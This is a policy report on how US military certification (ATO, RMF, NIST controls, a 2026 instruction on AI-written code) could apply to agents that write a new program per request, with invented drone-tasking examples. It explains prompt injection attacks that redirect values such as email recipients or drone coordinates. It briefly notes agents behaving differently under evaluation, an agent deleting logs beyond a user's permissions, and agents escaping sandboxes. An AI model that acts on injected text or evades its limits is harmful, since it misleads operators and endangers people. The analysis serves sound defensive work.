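# Certifying military systems that write a new control program for every request

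## How these systems work and what a certificate covers

Some AI agents act by writing software. A user types a request in ordinary language, a language model turns it into a short program, and a fixed piece of software runs that program using a list of approved functions. The system normally discards the program afterwards and writes a new one for the next request, even if the two requests are nearly the same.

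Before a military system enters service, officials examine one version of its software, along with records of what the system must do, which code does it and which tests confirmed it. Then someone signs for that version. A program-writing agent fits this process badly because it writes part of its code after the signing. For example, the program that steers a drone does not exist until the agent receives a request. Whether anyone can certify such a system depends on which part of it the certificate covers, and on what an official would accept in place of reading and testing the program itself.

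### From request to running program

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a design of this kind, called CaMeL, which addresses prompt injection attacks. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). His example is an everyday task: finding Bob's address in the user's last email and sending him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

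A language model, the generator, receives only the request, without any emails, files or search results. It writes the steps as a program in a restricted version of Python, which the designers picked because language models already write it well. An interpreter then breaks the program into individual operations and carries them out. The interpreter is conventional software that stays the same from one request to the next. Some operations call tools, which are functions that the program can use but not alter, such as one that fetches the latest email and one that sends a message.

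Finding an address in the body of an email means reading free text, which ordinary code does poorly. For that step, the program passes the email to a second, "quarantined" language model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the form the program specifies, in this case an email address.

The interpreter also records where each value came from. An email from outside is untrusted, so an address taken from that email is untrusted too. Policies on the tools use these records. In Willison's example, the program may fetch email freely but may send it only to a recipient the user already trusts. For any other address, the system can stop and ask the user. The interpreter, the tool interfaces and the policy checks form the enforcement layer.

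Designers adopted this arrangement because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model will read. A conventional agent works in a loop: the model picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action. A sentence planted in an email therefore enters the same stream of text as the user's orders. Willison wrote in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in the rest. He also doubted filters that use more AI to spot attacks, because even with a 99% detection rate, an attacker can look for the 1% that gets through. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter rule, under which untrusted input that an agent has taken in must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They give six designs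 that apply the rule. In one, "code-then-execute", the model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data. A hostile email can feed bad values into that program but cannot add a line to it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the same principle for plans of any kind, which are checked against security policies before they run and are not changed afterwards.

Bad values can still do a lot of damage. The DeepMind researchers found that in an earlier two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, an attacker who controls the meeting notes can replace Bob's address with another. The system then sends the document to the attacker while following exactly the steps the user wanted. CaMeL's record of origins is meant to catch this, but other tampering gets through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a three-line program that reads today's calendar, has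 a model format it and emails it to the user's boss. They concede that hostile text in the calendar can rewrite the body of that email. The design also doesn't help when the hostile text is in the request itself, for instance because the user pasted it there.

### One request, two programs

Suppose an operator at a command post types: "Move the nearest free drone over the bridge for an hour, avoid the no-fly box, and send the images to the intelligence cell." Given suitable tools, a generator could answer with the following program. (The tools and both programs in this example are invented.)

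```
bridge = locate("bridge")
box = get_zone("no-fly box")
drones = list_drones(status="free")
drone = nearest(drones, bridge)
route = plan_route(drone, bridge, avoid=box)
fly(drone, route)
images = observe(drone, bridge, minutes=60)
send(images, to="intelligence cell")
```

The next operator on shift wants the same thing and words it differently: "Get the intelligence cell an hour of pictures of the bridge from whichever free drone is closest, and keep it out of the no-fly box." The generator could now write:

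```
bridge = locate("bridge")
box = get_zone("no-fly box")
drones = list_drones(status="free")
routes = [plan_route(d, bridge, avoid=box) for d in drones]
best = shortest(routes)
fly(best.drone, best)
for minute in range(60):
    send(observe(best.drone, bridge, minutes=1), to="intelligence cell")
```

Both programs are fair readings of the request, but they can choose different drones. The program with `nearest` measures distance in a straight line. The program with `shortest` compares the routes the drones would have to fly, so it may well pick a different drone if the no-fly box lies between the closest one and the bridge. The program with `nearest` also sends all the images in one batch at the end of the hour, so if the radio link fails after forty minutes, the intelligence cell gets nothing. The program from the reworded request sends images every minute, so the cell would already have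 forty minutes of them.

The two programs also share some gaps. Neither covers what the drone does after the hour, how it gets home without crossing the box, or what happens if no drone is free. A human programmer could easily have left the same gaps, but in a conventional project a reviewer or tester would have had weeks to find them.

Hostile data could enter this example if the operator asked for "the bridge in this morning's patrol report". The program would then pass the report to a quarantined model to extract the coordinates. Someone who had tampered with the report could choose where the drone goes, but could not make the program do anything except observe a bridge and send images. A policy on the `fly` tool might block a false location, for example by limiting flights to the unit's own area, but the attacker could still send the drone anywhere within that area.

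### The three things one could certify

This report uses three terms from military certification. A baseline is the recorded and approved configuration of a system, meaning the version and settings of each component. Anyone who wants to change the system must get the change approved against that record. Traceability is a documented link from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and back again, so that all code has a stated reason to exist. An authority to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal acceptance of the cybersecurity risk of running a system. All three depend on someone being able to identify the software they apply to, and a program-writing agent has three candidates for that software.

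The generator consists of a large file of numbers (the model's weights), some standing instructions and some settings. An organization can record and freeze all of these, so the generator can have a baseline, at least where the organization controls its own copy and no outside supplier can replace the model. But the generator lacks traceability, because no identifiable part of the weights implements "avoid the no-fly box". A reviewer can only check whether the generator follows that instruction by trying it on many requests and examining the programs it produces.

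The generated program, by contrast, is short and readable, and a reviewer could easily trace it to the request. `avoid=box` implements the instruction about the no-fly box, and `minutes=60` implements the hour. But the program is written seconds before it runs, so having a person review each one would remove much of the speed that justified the agent. An automatic admission check can replace the reviewer for properties that a machine can verify.

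The enforcement layer is conventional software. It exists at the time of approval, it has versions, and engineers can write requirements for it and test them. For example, if the `fly` tool blocks any route that crosses a no-fly box, including the route home, the requirement traces to code in that tool and to a test of that code. It then doesn't matter whether the generated program includes `avoid=box`. A rule that `send` may deliver images only to approved recipients can be enforced and tested in the same way.

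Certifying only the enforcement layer would leave out much of what the operator asked for. The tools can keep every drone out of the box, but they cannot check whether the operator meant the road bridge or the rail bridge, or whether "nearest" referred to distance or flying time. Only the generated program settles those matters. A certificate for the enforcement layer covers what the system will not do, and for some uses that may be enough. If a drone photographs the wrong bridge, the mistake wastes an hour. But a system that passes the wrong bridge on as a target could kill people without breaking any rule about airspace or recipients.

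The enforcement layer also depends on people keeping it up to date. In a passage Willison quotes, the DeepMind researchers say one limitation of CaMeL is that users have to write and maintain its security policies. A no-fly box, for example, may move every day. Its coordinates determine where the drone can go, but they are data rather than code, so they might never appear in the software baseline. The usual fallback is to ask a human to approve doubtful actions, which becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. Willison worries that users who see too many requests will approve all of them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

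### Four meanings of "deterministic"

People who assess software for dangerous uses tend to ask whether it is deterministic. For a program-writing agent the word can mean at least four things:

- Same request, same program: if the operator types the same words again, the generator writes the same text.
- Same program, same actions: if the interpreter runs one program twice in the same circumstances, it makes the same tool calls with the same values.
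- Bounded timing: there is a known upper limit on how long the system takes.
- Predictable effects: a person can tell in advance what a request will cause to happen, including a request that nobody has tried before.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others, so a plain yes to the question tells a certifier very little.

Whether the same request gives the same program is the best studied of the four. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how freely the system picks among them. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, which in theory should make the output repeatable. Researchers at Thinking Machines tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman"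 to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the sentence gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. For example, if it adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens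 the model picks, and the texts differ from then on. What one user receives therefore depends on how busy the server is. When the researchers used routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same, but the routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

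It is hard to say how far this applies to generated programs. The experiment used prose and counted differences whether or not they mattered, such as "Queens" versus "New York City". Two programs that differ only in the name of a variable cause identical actions. An eight-line program is also not much longer than the stretch on which all 1,000 texts agreed. But changing the single word `nearest` can make a different drone take off. A certifier could settle the matter for a given generator by running the same kind of test on its users' actual requests.

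Suppose the organization accepts the loss of speed and gets a perfectly repeatable generator. Investigators can then replay an incident, and testers can confirm that a fault they saw last week is gone. But the problem of the two bridge programs remains. Each wording would reliably produce its own program, so the operator's choice of words would still decide which aircraft flies. Someone who has seen the result for one sentence could expect it again for that sentence, but could not predict the result for a sentence nobody has typed yet. Hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file, are repeatable but unpredictable in this way. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but if one letter changes, the only practical way to learn the new fingerprint is to compute it. Language models are much more regular than that, and similar requests probably lead to similar programs most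 of the time, but testing is needed to find out how often.

Repeatability also requires a fixed installation. Thinking Machines points out that a different graphics chip or a different version of the software library may return different numbers. A baseline for the generator would therefore have to cover the model, the hardware and the supporting software.

The other properties depend mostly on parts outside the generator. An interpreter can run the same program in the same way every time. The drone program will still pick a different aircraft if a different one is free, but conventional software also responds to circumstances, and testers know how to deal with that. A call to a quarantined model is harder to test because it brings a language model back into the run, so two runs on the same patrol report could return different coordinates. An interpreter can also stop any program that exceeds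 a time limit. The time the generator needs varies with program length and server load, which hardly matters for a request to watch a bridge but would rule the generator out of anything that has to react within milliseconds.

The enforcement layer can make the system's effects partly predictable. If the `fly` tool works and the coordinates are right, no drone will enter the box, although nobody can predict which drone will answer a request that has not been written yet.

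### Agents in US military service

Agent Network, an American military program, shows how close these questions are to practice. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced it on June 25, 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. Its lead office was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own. The department promises rigorous testing and names two contractors, Palantir and the smaller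 company Lumbra.

Lumbra sells software for coordinating agents, and its product page, *Nebula*, advertises full audit trails and human oversight on every agent action. Even if the vendor's claim is accurate, an audit trail is more useful for investigating what a system did than for deciding beforehand whether to certify it. Keeping track of agents may be hard anyway. A defense intelligence security official with no direct link to the program told Defense One, in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

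Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, went further and let agents work inside a live network. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that a unit called Task Force Lexington, set up in April, trained agents for particular jobs, tried them in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then gradually let them into the Army's part of the defense network. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them, and the command gradually loosens the restrictions. The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said at a conference on October 12, 2026, that no agent had yet strayed and that all work still had a human in the loop (Lawrence, 2026; MeriTalk, 2026). The reports don't explain what "retraining" involves. Whether it changes the model's weights or only its instructions, it produces a new configuration, and Eubank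 described the process as happening "daily and weekly". Such frequent changes are a problem for a certifier even if the agents don't generate new programs.

In a related pilot, Project Griffin, the Army is seeking agents that respond to attacks themselves, for example by adjusting firewalls or patching vulnerabilities. The requirements include an automated audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). The Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, which is worth $2.6 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* (2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, told the October conference that the agents would respond within parameters that a human operator sets.

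Public accounts of these efforts do not reveal whether the agents write programs as CaMeL does. An agent that adjusts a firewall might write new code for every incident, work in a loop with one tool call at a time, or only pick from a list of prepared responses, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern. The difference matters for approval because engineers can write, trace and test prepared responses before anyone signs off.

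## Authority to operate: fixed baselines under the Risk Management Framework

Every US military computer system, including an agent that tasks drones, needs an authority to operate before it goes into service. A senior official, called the authorizing official, grants it and can later limit or withdraw it. The official judges cybersecurity risk, meaning whether someone could steal or tamper with the system's information, disable the system or turn it against its owners. The procedure for reaching that judgment is the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it for federal agencies, and the Department of Defense applies it through Instruction 8510.01.

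When an agent writes a program for each request, the official has to decide whether the new program is a change to the approved system or just another input that the system processes.

### Which rules apply

On September 24, 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced a successor to the RMF, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, and criticized the older framework for relying too much on static checklists and manual work. MeriTalk reported that the construct "replaces" the RMF, but the written rules have changed more slowly. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), issued that November by a department information center, still included the RMF instruction, 8510.01. According to Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate's mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026), the department had not released its RMF update as of February 2026, and a Navy command was still giving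 feedback on a version it called "RMFNext". In mid-2026 the chief information officer's policy page, the Department of War's *Library*, still listed 8510.01 and showed no instruction for the construct.

An order could exist outside that public list, because some memos on the page require a department access card. Based on the public record, though, the announcement set a direction but did not cancel the instruction. A team seeking an ATO for a drone agent in 2026 would still have to follow the RMF's steps, and would benefit from building in the automated monitoring that the construct calls for.

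DoD (2025) adapted the framework for AI in its July 2025 *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. Organizations may choose how to apply the guide, but they may not use it to skip RMF steps. The guide has no section on agents or on models that write and run code, so applying it to the drone agent takes some interpretation.

### The drone agent, step by step

The RMF has seven steps: prepare, categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system and monitor it.

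During preparation, the team draws the authorization boundary around everything the ATO will cover. DoD divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, which hosts the model and provides computing power, storage and security monitoring. Only the infrastructure layer needs an ATO. The model goes through a lighter review called Assess Only, and the team adds the results to the infrastructure's file. The drone agent's interpreter, tool interfaces and policy checks don't fit either category exactly, but DoD compares the infrastructure layer to a "security wrapper", which fairly describes the enforcement layer too. The authorizing official needs a diagram of the boundary and a written agreement for each outside system the agent exchanges data with, such as the drones' ground control station and the intelligence cell's network.

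The team categorizes the system by rating the harm that would follow if its information leaked, was altered or became unavailable. For the drone agent, a leak would reveal what commanders are watching, and an altered coordinate would send an aircraft to the wrong place. An outage might matter less, since operators could task drones by hand. The ratings are difficult to set because the information the agent produces depends on what people ask for. A program that combines a week of patrol reports with drone images could produce something more sensitive than any of its sources. DoD recommends that teams re-examine a system's outputs at least at every reauthorization, but a new combination could appear with the next request. The official would therefore need a rating based on the most sensitive result the tools could produce together. DoD also groups autonomous vehicles with weapon systems, so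 the team may have to meet the department's requirements for control systems and its policy on autonomy in weapons.

The team then selects and implements controls, which are safeguards from a NIST catalog, Special Publication 800-53. The team records them in a security plan, along with any departures from the standard set and the reasons for them.

In the assessment, the official needs evidence that the controls work. For the model, DoD asks for its source, training background, scan results and cybersecurity test results, and for a software bill of materials, which is a list of components. If scans find a serious weakness that the team can't fix, the official can refuse the ATO or justify the risk in a tracked list of known problems and planned repairs. Scans examine existing code, so they can check the interpreter thoroughly but reveal little about programs the generator has yet to write.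 For those, the team has to test the generator on a sample of requests. However, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US National Security Agency and four other allied agencies, warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. DoD concedes that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

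At the authorization step, the authorizing official accepts the residual risk left by the controls, accepts it with conditions, or refuses it. According to DoD, authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. A drone agent could therefore hold a valid ATO and still confuse the road bridge with the rail bridge fairly often. Someone else has to decide whether it is accurate and safe enough to use.

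Monitoring continues for as long as the system operates, with a review of the controls at least once a year. ASD's ACSC and its partners complain that agents' logs tend to be long, repetitive and loosely structured, but an agent that writes an eight-line program leaves a compact record of what it set out to do. If the team stores the request, the program and every tool call with its values, an investigator can reconstruct a flight. But the people who watch the logs may be too slow to prevent harm. A July 2026 memorandum gives the department's cybersecurity service providers up to 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command (Edwards, 2026, *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*). The drone would have landed after one hour, so anything that must stop a bad program has to work automatically.

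### Controls written for known software

Several NIST controls assume that an organization can identify its software before the software runs. The table gives each control's catalog name and its requirement in plain words.

| Control | What the organization must do | Difficulty with a generated program |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2, "Baseline Configuration" | Keep a current record of the approved configuration | The record cannot contain a program that nobody has written yet |
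| CM-3, "Configuration Change Control" | Decide which kinds of change need approval, then review and record them | Every request might count as a change |
| CM-4, "Security Impact Analysis" | Work out a change's security effects before making it | The program runs seconds after the generator writes it |
| CM-7(5), "Authorized Software" | Block all software except what is on an approved list | The list cannot name the program in advance |
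| SI-7, "Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity" | Use tools that detect unauthorized changes | There is no approved copy to compare the program with |
| SC-18, "Mobile Code" | Decide which code from across a network may run, and control its use | The generator and the interpreter may be on different machines |

Software that enforces an approved list often recognizes programs by a fingerprint of the file. A generated program has a new fingerprint each time, so the list would block it. Approving only the interpreter avoids this, but lets anything the interpreter accepts run. This is a well-known weakness of general-purpose interpreters such as Python and PowerShell, which attackers favor because they are already present and approved. A restricted interpreter that can reach only eight tools is much safer. The approved list then, in effect, names tools instead of programs. ASD's ACSC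 and its partners recommend such a list, with specific versions that someone regularly checks.

Integrity checking needs a similar adjustment, because a generated program has no approved version to compare it with. A checking tool can still confirm that the interpreter, the tool interfaces and the model files are the approved versions. It can also confirm that the interpreter runs the same program text that passed the admission check, which would stop an intruder from substituting another program after the check. The allied agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code", which is possible for everything except the generated program.

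Mobile code is, roughly, software that arrives over a network and runs without anyone installing it. If the generator runs in a data center and the interpreter at a command post, each generated program nearly fits that description. DoD includes mobile code among its priorities for AI models in use and adds a requirement called "Prevent Automatic Execution". That requirement appears to conflict with an agent whose purpose is to run new code automatically. The team could argue that the admission check is the barrier the control calls for, or have a person press a button before each run.

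The guide is less helpful on change control. Its appendix includes change control, impact analysis and integrity checking among the priorities for developing AI, but leaves all three out of the priorities for AI in use. That makes sense for a model that engineers alter only during development, but an agent that writes code in service needs those controls most after deployment. The omission doesn't waive them, because DoD calls the appendix a starting point and separately requires every system to take its controls from a national instruction, CNSSI 1253.

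### A change or an input?

Suppose each generated program counts as a change to the baseline. A reviewer must then analyze it, have someone test it and record an approval before it runs. If a command post makes forty requests a day and each review takes half an hour, that is twenty hours of work, and most of the drones would leave too late to be useful. (A separate 2026 instruction covers when people must review AI-written code.)

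There is a good argument for this, although it is impractical. A generated program determines what the system does, just as installed code does. If a developer of conventional drone software replaced `nearest` with `shortest`, so that a different aircraft took off, the edit would go through change control. The generator can make the same substitution because an operator worded a request differently, and nobody reviews it.

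The argument for calling the program an input is that the system discards it after one run, leaving the interpreter, tools and policies unchanged. Organizations already treat database queries this way. A query is a short program in a formal language that the database interprets, and they don't reauthorize the database when an analyst writes a new query. On this view, the drone agent's baseline never changes in normal use, however many programs it runs.

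The control on change permits this view because each organization determines which kinds of change it will control. A security plan could state that generated programs are inputs, and the authorizing official could accept that. But the official would be judging risk, and the comparison between a generated program and a query needs testing before anyone relies on it.

A badly written query can delete a table or expose personnel records, but its effects normally stay inside the database, where permissions limit them and a backup can often reverse them. If an administrator added a function that let a query launch a drone, a security reviewer would want to examine that function and would not accept the argument that queries are only input. The drone agent has such functions from the start, in `fly` and `send`. Calling its programs inputs is reasonable only if every consequential action goes through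 a reviewed tool that enforces its policies regardless of what the program requests. An interpreter that lets programs open network connections or install packages does not meet this condition, because the programs can then bring in abilities that nobody assessed.

The authorization boundary therefore has to include the tools, the policies and the data that sets their limits. A clerk who can move the no-fly box or add a name to the list of approved recipients can change what every later program may do. The files that hold this data need an owner, restricted access and a record of changes.

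The timing of the checks matters too. The first bridge program fetches the no-fly box once, plans a route around it and then observes for an hour. If the box moves after thirty minutes, the program still uses the old limit. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe the general form of this fault, in which a system checks permissions once at startup and an attacker exploits the outdated approval. They recommend a central policy decision for each request. On an hour-long flight, a check at takeoff would still be too early, so the `fly` and `observe` tools would have to keep checking while the drone is in the air.

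An agent may also have broader permissions than the person using it. In an example from the same guidance, a user outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. A drone agent could make the same mistake if an operator asked it to watch the bridge and contact the intelligence cell, but was only allowed to do the first. Each tool therefore has to check the operator's permissions as well as the agent's.

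Checking each call separately can still miss harmful combinations. The allied agencies warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. For instance, a program might send every free drone to the same bridge, one permitted flight at a time, and leave the rest of the area unwatched. A limit on the number of drones per request would prevent that, but someone would have to foresee the problem to set the limit. Database administrators have had decades to learn what harmful queries look like, but nobody has comparable experience with programs that task drones.

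Some of the risk lies outside any boundary the team can draw. The `fly` interface may be inside the boundary while the ground control station belongs to another unit with its own ATO. The agencies note that tools may work outside the area an organization monitors, which makes their actions hard to account for. The agreement between the two systems would have to specify who logs the commands, who can stop them and how many commands the station will accept. In 2026, AI agents also got out of supposedly isolated test environments, so an official needs evidence that the system stays within its boundary as well as a diagram of that boundary.

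### When the model changes

Suppose the supplier releases a better model and the unit wants to use it as the generator. DoD says adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization. The team must assess and scan the new model and add the evidence to the system's file. The authorizing official then decides whether a new authorization is necessary. DoD says the system should need one if its risk posture (roughly, its overall exposure to risk) has changed.

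Whether a new generator changes the risk posture is debatable. The interpreter, tools and policies are the same, so every limit on the drones still applies. An official who relied entirely on those limits could reasonably leave the authorization unchanged. But within those limits, the new model may choose different drones, write much longer programs or send images to more of the approved recipients, and the old tests didn't cover it. If the official gave any weight to those test results, the team would have to repeat the tests before the change. The same applies to replacing the quarantined model, which can supply the coordinates a drone flies to.

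The generator's standing instructions need equal care, because editing one sentence could change the programs it writes as much as a new model would. The guide's advice on updates concerns models and their data, so a team would have to put the instructions under change control on its own initiative.

DoD wants organizations to define the conditions for retraining before a system enters service. This could work for a model that changes twice a year, but it would be demanding for agents like those at Army Cyber Command, which the command says it retrains daily and weekly. It also assumes the organization knows when the model changes, but a supplier that hosts the model on its own servers could update it without notice. The contract would have to fix the model version to keep the evidence valid. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend having a way to return to a version with known good behavior.

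### Continuous authorization

An ATO for frequently changing software soon goes out of date, so DoD uses continuous authorization. The official approves how the team monitors and changes the system, and the ATO then stays valid as approved changes go through, without a new application for each one. DoD requires three things for this. Its AI guide lists continuous monitoring, which lets the official see the state of the controls at any time, and active cyber defense, which lets defenders respond to an attack as it happens. The third, from a February 2022 memorandum, is an approved design for the automated pipeline that builds, scans and tests each new version before release.

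The construct extends the same idea to all systems. The Department of War divides a system's life into five phases:

- Design: engineers build security into the architecture.
- Build: they implement the design as the system reaches its first usable version.
- Test: they validate and stress the system before it reaches full capability.
- Onboard: they switch on automated monitoring at deployment.
- Operations: dashboards and alerts show threats as they arise, so that people can respond quickly.

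The drone agent's model, interpreter and tools would go through all five phases. The programs the agent generates would all appear in the operations phase, after testing had finished. An alert can help with a slow problem, such as a program that keeps a drone in the air too long, but it helps much less once the drone has entered the no-fly box or the images have gone to the wrong person.

A pipeline can only test programs that pass through it, so it will not have tested one that the generator has just written. The nearest substitute is to treat the admission check as a very fast pipeline. Software would examine each program for forbidden operations, confirm that it calls only approved tools, set a time limit, record the result and release the program to the interpreter. An official could approve that process once, based on evidence that the check rejects the programs it should.

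In an ordinary pipeline, developers who add a feature also write tests for what it is supposed to do. The admission check cannot test a generated program this way, because nobody has written tests for a request that an operator typed a few seconds earlier. Continuous authorization could plausibly cover the security limits on generated programs, but the approved process would provide no evidence that a particular program does what the operator wanted.

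Another argument for continuous authorization doesn't transfer well to programs written for a single request. In *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, written for the software company Rise8, Kroger (2026) objects that officials expect new software to be perfect while they leave flawed software in service. If the current version has 100 vulnerabilities and the new one has 90, he argues, they should approve the new one. That is sensible for successive versions of one product, and it could apply to a new version of the generator. But a program written today to watch a bridge doesn't replace one written yesterday to find a convoy, so there is no earlier version to compare it with.

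In July 2025, DoD said it would continue to define criteria for AI systems to achieve continuous authorization. In mid-2026, the Department of War's library listed a general memorandum on continuous authorization and two documents for conventional software pipelines, but no equivalent for AI.

Approvals are also harder to reuse. One of the construct's principles is reciprocity, under which a second organization accepts the first one's assessment instead of repeating the work. If a second unit adopted the drone agent with its own aircraft, its own zones and a tool for sending orders to ground troops, it could reuse the evidence about the interpreter. It would have to gather new evidence about what generated programs can do, because that depends on the tools.

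### Low-risk tasks and "accredited decisions"

ASD's ACSC and its allied partner agencies are stricter than the department's own guide. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and say that organizations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access. Their advice is not binding, and they acknowledge that agents are already used in defense. But the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, co-wrote the advice, so an official who approved a drone agent should expect to explain why they departed from it. To limit the agent to low-risk tasks, the team would have to remove the tools that make high-risk tasks possible. Sorting its existing requests by risk would not be enough, because the next request could be either low or high risk.

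If an organization goes further, the agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action. They insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. For the drone agent, `fly` and `send` could always wait for confirmation, while `locate` and `list_drones` run without it. The operator would see the aircraft, the route and the recipient, which are easier to judge than the program. The agencies also suggest a second agent to check new tasks against policy before they run. This may catch some errors, but it is open to Willison's objection to AI filters, that an attacker can keep trying until something gets past.

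The agencies say that current methods for evaluating agents can react to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". This weakens the assessment step for every kind of agent and strengthens the case for relying on tools and policies, which engineers can test by established methods.

Officials who want more autonomy have met the same problem. Brian Hermann, who runs cyber acquisition programs at the Defense Information Systems Agency, told a conference in June 2026 that he would like to automate 75 to 80% of what a defensive cyber operator does each day. According to MeriTalk, he thinks the department is not yet ready to let AI make such decisions on its own at scale. He said it would first have to know how to be confident that "those could be accredited decisions" and that adversaries had not hijacked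 them, and he also worried about an attacker poisoning the AI. "Accreditation" is an older word for the official approval of a system, so Hermann was asking for approval of the AI's decisions, which an ATO for its software doesn't provide.

Hermann described a gradual path for network defense. People would at first review and approve each response rule that an AI proposed, then let some rules take effect immediately as they gained confidence. A drone unit could similarly have operators confirm every program at first, and later let through the kinds they had never rejected. But a defensive rule stays in place, so people can inspect and correct it after it takes effect, whereas a drone program runs once and is discarded. The operators' record of approvals would also cover only one model with one set of instructions, so the unit would have to start a new record after an update.

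## The 2026 instruction on AI-generated code

Even if an authorizing official agrees to treat generated programs as inputs and approves the drone agent without anyone reading them, a separate software policy may still require someone to read them. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), or Instruction 8430.01, took effect on September 8, 2026, and includes rules for code that AI writes. It covers all software throughout its life, except that software paid for from research and prototype budgets is exempt until it enters acquisition or operational use. A drone agent at a command post would therefore have to comply.

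The rules fit the familiar routine of a programmer asking a model for code, checking it and adding it to a codebase (the stored source code from which a team builds its product). But the program that sends a drone to the bridge runs once and never enters a codebase.

### The demands, applied to the drone program

Under the instruction, AI-generated code counts as "unverified input", and the developer and the government remain responsible for the result of using it. A well-built enforcement layer already treats programs as unverified, because its tools check every call no matter which model wrote the program.

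Teams must also set up a review process that reflects risk. At a minimum, a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality. A program that calls `fly` or `send` seems to need this review, since it can put an aircraft in the wrong place or release intelligence to the wrong people. Switching from `nearest` to `shortest` can send a different aircraft, and an operator would reasonably call that a change, even if the team replies that the program only uses those tools without changing them.

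All AI-generated code, including scripts, must go through the same or similar review and security testing as handwritten code. Before the code joins a codebase, reviewers must look for security vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs, intellectual property and license problems, and badly implemented security controls. For eight lines of tool calls, the license check hardly matters, but the search for subtle bugs matters a lot because a reviewer might notice that neither bridge program brings the drone home. However, nobody adds the program to a codebase, so the instruction sets no effective deadline for its review. The obvious substitute would be to require the review before the program runs, but the department did not write that.

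A broader rule requires all software operated on the department's networks, whoever wrote it, to have machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build and its security. The bridge program's software bill of materials would list only the interpreter and eight tools. For build integrity, the system would have to show that the approved generator wrote the program and that nobody altered it before it ran. Evidence of security is harder to produce because nobody has had time to test the program.

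Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. They may not enter non-public information into a generative AI service unless it is approved and runs on the department's systems. A request to watch a bridge would normally be non-public, so the generator would have to run on those systems.

### Does the instruction cover a program that runs once?

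On a strict reading, each generated program is software operated on the network, so every rule applies to every request. The text supports this reading quite well. The Department of War defines software as instructions that cause a computer to perform an operation, and sets no minimum length or lifetime. The review rule covers "all code suggested or generated by AI". Another paragraph applies the AI rules to automation that uses AI, although it mainly concerns automated testing and deployment.

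On a narrow reading, the AI rules govern only development. They appear in section 3.6, "AI in Software Development", which holds developers and development teams accountable for the code and calls for review before it joins a codebase. On this reading, the rules would not cover an agent that writes programs for operators after the developers have finished. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) and MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* both present the rules as procedures for developers. GitLab, which sells development tools, describes review in *The Pentagon wants to know who checks code when AI writes it* as the approval a change needs before it merges into the codebase. None of these accounts discusses programs written at run time, so they show how people usually understand the rules but not how the department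 would decide this case.

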